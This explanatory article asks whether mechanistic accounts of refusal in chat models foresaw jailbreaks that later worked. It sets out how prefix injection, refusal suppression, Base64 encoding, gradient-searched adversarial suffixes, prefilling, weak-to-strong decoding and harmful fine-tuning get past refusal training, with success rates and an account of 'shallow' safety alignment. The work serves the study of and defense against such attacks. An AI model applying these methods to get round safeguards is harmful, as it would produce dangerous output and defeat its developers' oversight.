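# Did internal explanations of refusal anticipate the jailbreaks that later worked?

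## Refusal, jailbreaks and what counts as anticipating an attack

*Refusal* is when a chat model declines a request that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. For example, a model will usually apologize to a user who asks how to forge a passport, and may offer to help with something else. A *jailbreak* is an input or manipulation that makes a refusal-trained model comply with a harmful request. Since 2023, some researchers have kept finding new jailbreaks, while others have studied the computations inside models to learn what produces a refusal. Comparing the dates of their findings can show whether the explanations predicted which jailbreaks would later work.

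Some researchers expect internal explanations of refusal to anticipate jailbreaks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that by understanding how jailbreaks work, "we can anticipate the means through which a user might bypass existing safeguards".

Whether explanations of refusal anticipate jailbreaks matters because testers can try only a finite number of inputs, and a model that refuses all of them may comply with the next one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list safety guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need an understanding of mechanisms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes interpretability findings among the types of evidence for a *safety case*, a developer's structured argument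 that a system is safe enough to use. But if knowing how refusal works inside a model does not reveal which inputs will defeat it, that knowledge is weak support for claims about untested inputs, though it might still help with repairing or monitoring the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) takes the more modest position that findings about refusal can suggest tests of whether a safeguard generalises, but do not certify a model's overall safety. Even suggesting such tests requires some foresight, since a useful test starts from a guess about where the safeguard will fail.

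### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text. At that stage, it continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

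Chat models learn to refuse during further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and adjust the model's *weights* (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to score replies as those people would, and developers train the chat model to produce replies that score highly. A refusal should score well when the request is harmful and badly when it is harmless. Developers call refusing a harmless request *over-refusal*, and the need to avoid it limits how cautious they can make a model.

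Nobody training a model to refuse writes a list of forbidden inputs or chooses the internal computation that will produce a refusal. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Researchers therefore still have to find out how far refusal extends to requests unlike the training examples, and what in the model produces it. Training a model to refuse also doesn't necessarily remove the information it has about forging passports.

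### How researchers count successes

An attacker can try to jailbreak a model by rewording a request, setting it in a story, translating it, or running a search for odd strings of characters that change the reply. With more access, an attacker can fix how the model's reply begins or alter the model itself. Researchers usually measure all of these attacks by *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge rates as harmful compliance. They typically apply the attack to each request in a fixed list and pass the model's replies to the judge, which is nearly always a program.

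The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading, because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an ASR is a fraction of requests and not of attempts. If one successful attempt is enough for a request to count, more attempts mean a higher rate. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that when *p* = 0.01, the rate rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, though the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 replies per request to choose from and the other had one.

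The judge can matter even more. Early studies matched keywords, counting a reply as a success if it lacked a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls this a weak proxy, because a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. Many later judges are language models with written instructions. One widely used set comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which found that earlier automated judges overstated success compared with human readers. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply gets two ratings from 1 to 5, for how specific and how convincing it is, and a formula combines them into a score between 0 and 1. For example, two ratings of 3 give (3 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

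The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how the replies are scored. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are scarce in training data and gave them to three models. Keyword matching put the attack success rate at 96.0%, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions put it at 2.7%. When the researchers read the replies that a scoring program had selected from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 translated the request back into English without answering it.

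Better judges narrow the gap but don't close it. Mu compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. Another judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of replies in the second set, but roughly one in three of the successes it reported were failures according to those labels.

Errors like these also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected ASR as

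(true-positive rate × true success rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true success rate)).

In their worked example, an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still reports a 60% success rate for one system and 46% for the other, because it overcounts successes on the first and undercounts them on the second. A success rate alone is therefore little evidence of how well an attack works. It is safer to compare it with the rate for unaltered requests in the same experiment, using the same judge and the same number of attempts.

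### Looking inside a model

Today's chat models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Each layer adds to the list and does not replace it: an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write this as

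new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output.

The running sum at each token position is the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and writes to.

Consider a toy model whose activations hold three numbers, where real ones hold thousands. A user asks it how to forge a passport. At the last token of the question, the residual stream enters a layer as (1, 1, 1). Attention adds (2, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (1, 2, 1), so the stream leaves as (4, 4, 2). For a question about baking bread, it leaves the same layer as (1, 0, 2). Subtracting the second result from the first gives (3, 4, 0), a *direction* in the space of possible activations that points from the harmless question towards the harmful one. Rescaled to length one, the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

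We score an activation along this direction by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The passport question scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6, and the bread question scores 0.6. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Here it could be a simple rule that any score above 3 means "harmful", though a serious probe needs many labelled examples and a test on examples it has not seen. Even a good probe shows only a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* stresses that a model's activations may carry information that the model never uses.

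Researchers test for causes by changing the activations. Subtracting 5.6 times the direction from the passport activation leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2), which scores zero. If the model now answers the question, the direction contributed to the refusal. Adding five times the direction to the bread activation gives (4, 4, 2). If the model then declines to discuss bread, that is evidence that the direction can induce refusal. Researchers used such interventions to identify the *refusal direction*, a vector whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction that steers refusal does not rule out other ways the model might represent it.

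The toy example also shows how an explanation can be correct and still give no warning. If the score controls refusal, any wording of the passport question that keeps the score low will get an answer. But which wordings keep it low depends on how the earlier layers turn text into a score, and the direction alone doesn't contain that information.

An *internal account* of refusal explains it in terms of a model's activations, its components or its token-by-token output probabilities. A *behavioural account* uses only how developers trained the model and its inputs and outputs. The boundary is a little arbitrary. For example, *shallow alignment*, the idea that safety training changes the output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, counts as internal even though researchers can measure it without looking at activations.

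### Five questions and five verdicts

Whether an account anticipated an attack depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Was the account public before the attack? The date that counts is that of the first public version, usually a preprint. If a single paper introduces both an attack and its explanation, readers cannot tell which came first, and the explanation earns no credit for foresight.

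2. Did the account name the kind of input? "Some input will get through" is a safe bet about almost any model. "Harmful requests in the form of a recipe will get through" is a prediction.

3. Did the prediction follow from the internal evidence? People who have only read a model's replies make guesses too, and some of the guesses are good. Anyone who knows that a developer wrote nearly all the safety examples in English might suspect trouble in other languages. An internal account deserves credit for what it adds to such suspicions. This is the hardest of the five to answer, because it calls for a judgement about what people would have expected without the internal work.

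4. Did the attack succeed as predicted, and by how much? A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 5% to 90% both confirm the forecast that an attack "will help", but only one of them would alarm a developer.

5. What access did the attack need? Some attacks need only a prompt, which any user can type. *Prefilling* means fixing the first tokens of the model's own reply so that it continues from them, and it works only where the service or the software permits it. Other attacks need the weights, which confines them to people who hold the model's files. The answer does not change the verdict, but it changes what the verdict is worth. Foreseeing that someone with the weights can switch refusal off gives little guidance about a stranger with a text box.

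Each pair of account and attack then gets one of five verdicts. The examples are invented, and all concern an imaginary component that triggers refusal.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | The account came first and gave internal grounds for expecting this kind of input to succeed, and it did. | A team finds that the component reads only a request's first sentence and warns that harmful second sentences will get through, and a year later an unrelated group shows that they do. |
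| Built from the account | Attackers used the account's findings or measurements to design the attack. | A group measures the component while it searches for openings that keep it inactive, and the openings work. |
| Explained afterwards | The attack was public first, and the account later supplied an internal reason for its success. | Users have long got answers by asking in verse, and a team then finds that verse barely activates the component. |
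| Silent | The account gave no specific grounds for expecting either success or failure. | An attack spread over fifty mild messages succeeds, and the team has studied only single messages. |
| Contradicted | The result went against what the account gave reason to expect, usually because an attack that should have failed succeeded. | A team reports that the component responds to meaning whatever the wording, and a plain rewording gets past it. |

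The same account can anticipate one attack and be silent on another. A general warning that refusal is brittle counts as silent on any particular attack, because it would have fitted all of them equally well. "Built from the account" needs a separate category because the attackers knew the explanation and worked to exploit it. Their success is good evidence that the explanation describes something causal, but much weaker evidence that it would have helped anyone predict an attack that other people found by other means.

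### Why the order of events matters

Ranking "anticipated" above "explained afterwards" may seem odd, since whether an account fits an attack doesn't depend on which came first. Philosophers of science have long debated this issue as *prediction* versus *accommodation*, where accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known.

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) examines the common view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when it turns up after the theory. Maher's best-known argument for this view compares two people who predict that the hundredth toss of a coin will be heads. One makes the prediction after watching the first 99 tosses, and recites those results along with it. The other predicts all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same theory and the same evidence, yet the second person's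 prediction for the hundredth toss seems far more trustworthy. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas reciting known results is not.

Interpretability researchers have unusual freedom to fit explanations to jailbreaks they already know about. A model with dozens of layers and thousands of numbers in each activation gives them many quantities to compare between prompts that worked and prompts that failed, and some of those quantities will differ by chance. In the context of interpretability, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares fitting known facts to scoring well on training data, and predicting new facts to scoring well on a test set.

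The main reply comes from the philosopher John Worrall, who argues against Maher in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the time order of theory and evidence does not affect how well the evidence supports the theory. He thinks it depends on whether the theorist needed the evidence to set some adjustable part of the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains. A physicist who uses a pattern of light and dark bands to calculate the wavelength of sodium light cannot present the same pattern as independent support for the wave theory. The apparent backward motion of the planets did support Copernicus, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries, because it followed from the idea of a moving Earth without any special adjustment.

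Two explanations can both count as "explained afterwards" and yet differ in how well they are supported. One team might extract a direction from ordinary English requests and then find that it also accounts for an older attack, with nothing changed. Another might search through layers until some measurement separates that attack's successes from its failures. The first explanation has much better support, and on Worrall's view its late date does not weaken that support. The date still matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an explanation found after the attack, however well supported, came too late to warn anyone about it.

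## 2023: an explanation of jailbreaks from behaviour alone

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. Their paper, *Jailbroken*, is the best-known behavioural account of jailbreaks, and so the one that internal accounts have to improve on. They studied commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic and could see only the replies, so they argued from what was publicly known about training.

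### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues call the first weakness *competing objectives*. Predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two. This conflict comes partly from training. The training objective of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model and a term for predicting pretraining text. Even safety training therefore trades away some safety to keep the model good at predicting text.

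Two families of attack follow from this idea. In *prefix injection*, the attacker instructs the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, cooperative phrase. The model complies because its training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In the pretraining text, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such a phrase, so an answer becomes more probable. In *refusal suppression*, the attacker sets rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Following those rules makes the tokens that normally open a refusal less probable, and once the model has started to answer, it tends to continue.

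The other weakness is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form unlike any of its safety examples. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn it from pretraining text, but safety trainers probably never included harmful requests written in it. The researchers used the same reasoning to list many other candidate jailbreaks, including ciphers, misspellings, synonyms for sensitive words, unusual output formats, and a harmful request buried among unrelated ones. They also named translation into other languages but didn't test it.

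### How well the attacks worked

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. These included the unaltered request as a control, several deliberately weakened versions of attacks, and four popular jailbreaks from a public website. They used 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and read every reply themselves. They counted a reply as a success if it was harmful and on topic. The table gives success rates for a selection of the methods, as percentages of the 32 requests.

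| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prefix injection | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Refusal suppression | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| Base64 | 34 | 38 | 3 |
| Request buried among unrelated ones | 44 | 47 | 25 |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75 | 0 | 97 |
| Five techniques combined | 94 | 81 | 3 |
| Any of 28 methods | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row, which the researchers call an adaptive attack, counts a request as broken if any one of 28 methods works on it. This makes the result less alarming than it looks, because 28 independent attempts that each succeed 15% of the time would break about 99% of requests. The combined attack is more impressive because it needed only one prompt per request. It also succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% of the time on Claude when tested on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing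 their attacks.

The weakened versions test the explanation more directly. When Wei and colleagues replaced the cooperative opening with a neutral greeting, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, or from seven of the 32 requests to two. When they reversed the rules in refusal suppression, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers, success fell to zero on all three models. The wording therefore mattered, as the theory implies, but the first comparison rests on few successes, and the results don't show that a conflict between training objectives was the cause. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that without access to the models they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, and they leave a mechanistic explanation of safety training to future research.

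Their scoring was also generous, because it ignored whether an answer was accurate or useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* later tested 37 methods with its stricter judge and usually found scores well below those in the papers that introduced them, citing Wei and colleagues on this point. It also found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusal tended to make a model's answers worse.

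### Suffixes that force an agreeable opening

Later in July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which used a search program instead of a person to write jailbreaks. The program adds a string of tokens, called an *adversarial suffix*, to the end of a harmful request and revises the suffix step by step. At each step it uses the model's gradients (estimates of how a small change in the input would alter the output) to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish. The attacker needs the weights of at least one model to compute the gradients, but the resulting suffix is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat window.

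"Best" needs a definition, and the one that Zou and colleagues chose is the most interesting part of the attack for the question of foresight. The search doesn't look for a suffix that makes a complete harmful answer probable. It looks for one that makes the model open its reply by agreeing to the request. If the agreeable opening consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the program tries to minimise

−log [*p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ)],

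where each probability takes into account the request, the suffix and the earlier tokens of the opening. Nothing in the formula concerns the rest of the reply. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful request has many possible answers, so aiming at one exact text would be too narrow, whereas the same kind of opening suits almost any request. They expected a model that had begun by agreeing to go on and answer, and they describe the opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode".

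A suffix found this way worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% of those to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. When the researchers tried several suffixes on each request, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Asking in plain words for an agreeable opening had worked on 5.7%, 13.1% and 0% respectively. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

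Nguyen and colleagues ran a shorter version of the search in 2026. On Vicuna, they measured a 90% success rate by keyword matching and 34% with a language model as judge. With the same judge, the unaltered requests had a 24% success rate. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that two versions of the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, possibly because developers had trained those models against such suffixes.

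The success of this search was a strong hint that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. If safety training had made models equally ready to refuse at every point, forcing the opening would have helped an attacker little, since the model could have refused a sentence later. Zou and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on models that accept images, where fixing the first token alone was often enough. Wei and colleagues had noticed that Base64 worked much better when the reply was encoded as well, and inferred that the part of a reply already written affects whether the model refuses. None of these researchers had yet measured how the effect of safety training varies along a reply. Researchers did not get a clearer picture of what a suffix changes inside a model until June 2024.

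### What the account could forecast

The same five verdicts apply to a behavioural account, except that its predictions must follow from facts about training rather than internal evidence. Role-play prompts and simple encodings were already circulating when *Jailbroken* came out, so their verdict is "explained afterwards". The paper's new attacks count as "built from the account", because Wei and colleagues used their two ideas to design them. The suffix attack mostly belongs in the same category. Zou and colleagues credit *Jailbroken*, among other work, for the idea of forcing an agreeable opening, though nothing in it suggested that a string of gibberish would do this.

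The account did better on attacks that nobody had yet tested properly. It gave good reasons to expect jailbreaks wherever an attacker can control how a reply begins, and wherever a model understands a format or language that its safety training neglected. Translation is the clearest example of an anticipated attack, since the paper names it and explains why it might work. Such weaknesses were still present when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI's o3 failed mainly on certain kinds of obfuscation and on low-resource languages.

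Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would understand more formats like Base64, which attackers could then use. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64, which is why the Base64 attack scored 3% on it and 34% on GPT-4. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Across 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. These results support the prediction that larger models would understand more formats, but they provide little evidence about refusal, because the benchmarks measured how many questions a jailbroken model answered correctly.

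The account was much weaker on details. It gave no way to predict that burying a request among unrelated ones would work on 44% of requests to GPT-4 while swapping letters for similar-looking symbols would work on 9%, although both count as mismatched generalization. It also gave no way to predict which jailbreaks would work on which models. The role-play prompt that succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo never succeeded on Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless question about unicorns when it appeared inside that prompt. Wei and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play, but only after they saw these results.

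The two categories are also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses them to sort attacks, but their breadth makes them weak evidence of foresight, just as a general warning that refusal is brittle would be. An internal account could improve on them if researchers could use it to predict which unfamiliar inputs will fail to trigger refusal, and how often.

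### The first looks inside, summer to December 2023

Researchers began studying refusal in models' activations within weeks of *Jailbroken*. *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, a post from a summer 2023 research programme, computed a "refusal vector" for Llama-2-7B-Chat from examples of declining and answering. Subtracting it from the activations at a middle layer made the model give opinions and repeat stereotypes that it normally declined to discuss. The post proposes that if subtracting a vector easily produces unacceptable output, some prompt could probably produce it too. This connects activations to jailbreaks, but the post doesn't identify what kind of prompt would work. One reader also asked how much prompting effort a vector of a given strength is equivalent to. Without an answer, the method can't be used to forecast success rates.

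In October, *Representation Engineering* (2023) identified a direction in the activations of Vicuna-13B that separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy stayed above 90% when the requests included either a hand-written jailbreak that worked about half the time or an adversarial suffix that nearly always worked. These jailbreaks evidently did not work by making harmful requests look harmless to the model, which fits Wei and colleagues' theory of competing objectives better than their theory of mismatched generalization. Amplifying the harmfulness signal also affected behaviour, raising refusals of harmful requests under the suffix attack from 16% to 83%. But both attacks were already public, so these results are at best a partial explanation after the fact.

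The same paper contains the closest thing from 2023 to a forecast based on a model's internals. When the researchers added a "happiness" direction to the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, its compliance with harmful instructions rose from zero to 100%, while adding "sadness" left it at zero. They suggested that attackers might exploit emotional manipulation. Persuasive prompts later became one of the stronger attacks, with a success rate of 52.7% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests under the language-model judge. However, persuading a model with logical appeals or misrepresentation is too different from adding a happiness direction for the paper to have anticipated these attacks.

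In November, *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) turned activation steering into an attack on safety-trained models. Later work took two December studies much further. One of them, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), compared pretrained models with their chat versions token by token on 1,000 varied instructions. For Llama 2, the chat model's chosen token was also the pretrained model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions. The differences were largest early in a reply, and words of apology and refusal were among those that changed most often. This was the measurement needed to explain the success of forced openings, though Lin and colleagues were mainly studying how chat models acquire their helpful style.

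Four days after that paper, on 8 December, *Refusal mechanisms* described a search for the components that produce refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The post used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests with the same sentence structure, and copied activations from the model's processing of a harmful request into its processing of a harmless one. Copying the output of six *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention step, could make the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie. Suppressing those heads did not stop the model refusing harmful requests, so other parts of it could also trigger refusal. Subtracting the average difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests did suppress refusal, and the post called that difference a "refusal direction". It left how jailbreaks get past refusal for later work.

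## Early 2024: prefilling attacks and the first few output tokens

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues asked models to begin their replies agreeably, but the models could ignore the request. Prefilling removes that option, because the attacker writes the first words of the reply. Any refusal then has to come partway through an answer.

### Attacks first, then measurements

The earliest published attack of this kind appears to be in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, October 2023). The researchers ran open models on their own computers, where they could raise any token's probability until the model was certain to pick it. They used this to force each reply to start with a short agreeable phrase. Because models sometimes refused a sentence later, the researchers also replaced certain negative words with their opposites whenever the model was about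 to produce one. A judge model rated 91% of the replies from Vicuna-7B as harmful, and 69% of those from a model derived from Llama 2. When the prompt only asked for the same opening, the rates were 87% and 24%.

In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (December 2023), Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply themselves instead of altering probabilities. They reasoned that safety-training data usually consists of complete replies, so a model given the start of a compliant reply will tend to finish it. One of the researchers read and judged the replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Starting the reply with a single agreeable sentence produced harmful replies to 35% of requests, up from 0.4% with no attack. Adding the first words of an actual answer, broken off mid-sentence, raised the rate to 91%. An automated judge put this last rate at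 only 66%, apparently because it gave too much weight to apologies in replies that were otherwise harmful. Some of the successful replies were vague or possibly wrong.

The first relevant measurement came between these two papers, in early December, when Lin and colleagues published their token-by-token comparison of chat and pretrained models. They also noticed that a model with no chat training could give a good answer when given a suitable opening, but they drew no conclusion about attacks.

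In January 2024, Zhao, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for harmful questions in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy they had fine-tuned to answer such questions. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of a reply and converged later. They then used this finding to attack much larger models. For each possible next token, the attacker multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio of the small unsafe model's probability to the small safe model's. The ratios strongly favour agreement at the start of a reply. Later they approach 1, so the large model's probabilities change little. The attack succeeded on over 99% of requests in two test sets, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as an automated variant of prefilling.

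In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues published the best-known explanation of these attacks, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Prefilling already had its present name by then. They cite two attack projects from that year as "very recent concurrent work", so they do not claim to have predicted prefilling. Their contribution was to argue that prefilling, adversarial suffixes and two other known attacks all exploit one weakness, which they called *shallow safety alignment*.

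### How shallow is refusal?

Qi and colleagues first gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then added refusal openings to the replies of the pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. Without these openings, that model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply started with an apology and a statement that it could not help, the rate fell to 2.1%. Four other openings reduced it to between 5.4% and 16.4%. For Google's pretrained Gemma-7B, the most effective opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

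A pretrained model can do this because it has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to do what they declined. Training therefore only has to make the model start with a refusal for it to look safe. In one experiment from *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), writing a refusal opening into the replies of a Llama-3.1-8B agent made it refuse every harmful task in one test set, but also many harmless tasks in others.

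This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that real chat models rely on it. To find out, Qi and colleagues needed to know what a chat model would do in the middle of a harmful answer, a place it rarely reaches by itself. They collected harmful answers to the 330 instructions from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position *k* in an answer, they showed the chat model and the pretrained model the same instruction and the same first *k* − 1 tokens, and compared their predictions for the next one. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

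D(chat ‖ base) = Σ *p*_chat(*v*) × log [*p*_chat(*v*) / *p*_base(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they disagree.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that continues the answer. At the first position, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the pretrained model gives 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 2.22. Twenty tokens into the answer, the chat model gives 0.20 and 0.80 and the pretrained model still gives 0.10 and 0.90, so the divergence is only about 0.04. Qi and colleagues found that in both Llama 2 and Gemma the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had barely changed how the models continue a harmful answer once it has started.

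The danger is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful reply into two factors:

*P*(harmful reply) = *P*(first token) × *P*(rest of the reply, given the first token).

If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model gives the harmful reply about once in 1,100 attempts and will pass most safety tests. An attacker who prefills the first token replaces 0.001 with 1, which raises the probability of the harmful reply to 0.9.

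### Why training rewards the shortcut

Neither of the usual training methods does much to teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, and nobody naturally writes an example that gives half the instructions for a crime and then declines to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

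Changing only the first few tokens of a reply also incurs little of the penalty that reinforcement learning usually applies for drifting from the earlier model. Qi and colleagues inferred this part of their argument from how training generally works, since they had no access to the data or methods behind Llama 2 and Gemma. Their reasoning resembles that in *Jailbroken*, but they could measure where in a reply the effect of training fades.

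### Four attacks with one explanation

In the simplest test, prefilling, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each harmful answer and let it continue. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five. Even with forty tokens, 43% of the continuations were not fully harmful. Safety training may have had some effect deeper in the reply, but the judge counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, and even the pretrained model had reached only 68.6% on the same instructions.

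Adversarial suffixes fit the explanation almost by design, because Zou and colleagues searched for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, regardless of the rest of the reply.

In the third attack, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2023, the attacker asks the same plainly worded question many times, varies how randomly the software picks tokens, and keeps the most harmful reply. If only the first few tokens of a reply protect the model, one reply that happens not to open with a refusal is enough, and many attempts make such a reply likely.

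The last attack changes the model's weights. Researchers already knew in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples could undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-answer pairs and examined it after every few weight updates. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of each answer produced the largest errors and therefore the largest corrections, and the model's predictions changed most at those positions.

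Harmless training data can have a similar but milder effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to write database queries, its ASR reached 13.6% after ten updates and was still only 14.9% after more than 600. They suggest that the chat model was likely to open its replies with a friendly phrase, whereas the new examples went straight to the answer. Training the model to skip that phrase may have disturbed its refusal openings too.

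### Teaching a model to change course

If shallowness causes these failures, deeper safety training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. About half the time, the model was trained to refuse from the start. Otherwise, it was given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to break off and refuse. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers. Afterwards, the model diverged from the pretrained model much more than before at later positions in harmful answers. In a standard comparison of helpfulness, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

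The table gives the ASR of each attack, in per cent, on the original model and on the retrained one.

| Attack | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix, first test set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial suffix, second test set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling, first test set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated sampling, second test set | 84.3 | 1.0 |
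| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning to adopt an obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a hidden trigger phrase | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |

The large drop for prefilling is unsurprising, since the new examples trained the model on exactly that task. Suffixes and repeated sampling are fairer tests of the theory because neither appeared in the training. Both became much less effective, though suffixes still worked on nearly one request in five, and some of the improvement may have come simply from the additional refusal training.

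Deliberate fine-tuning remained a serious problem, because teaching a model to refuse later in a reply does not prevent an attacker from training it to stop refusing.

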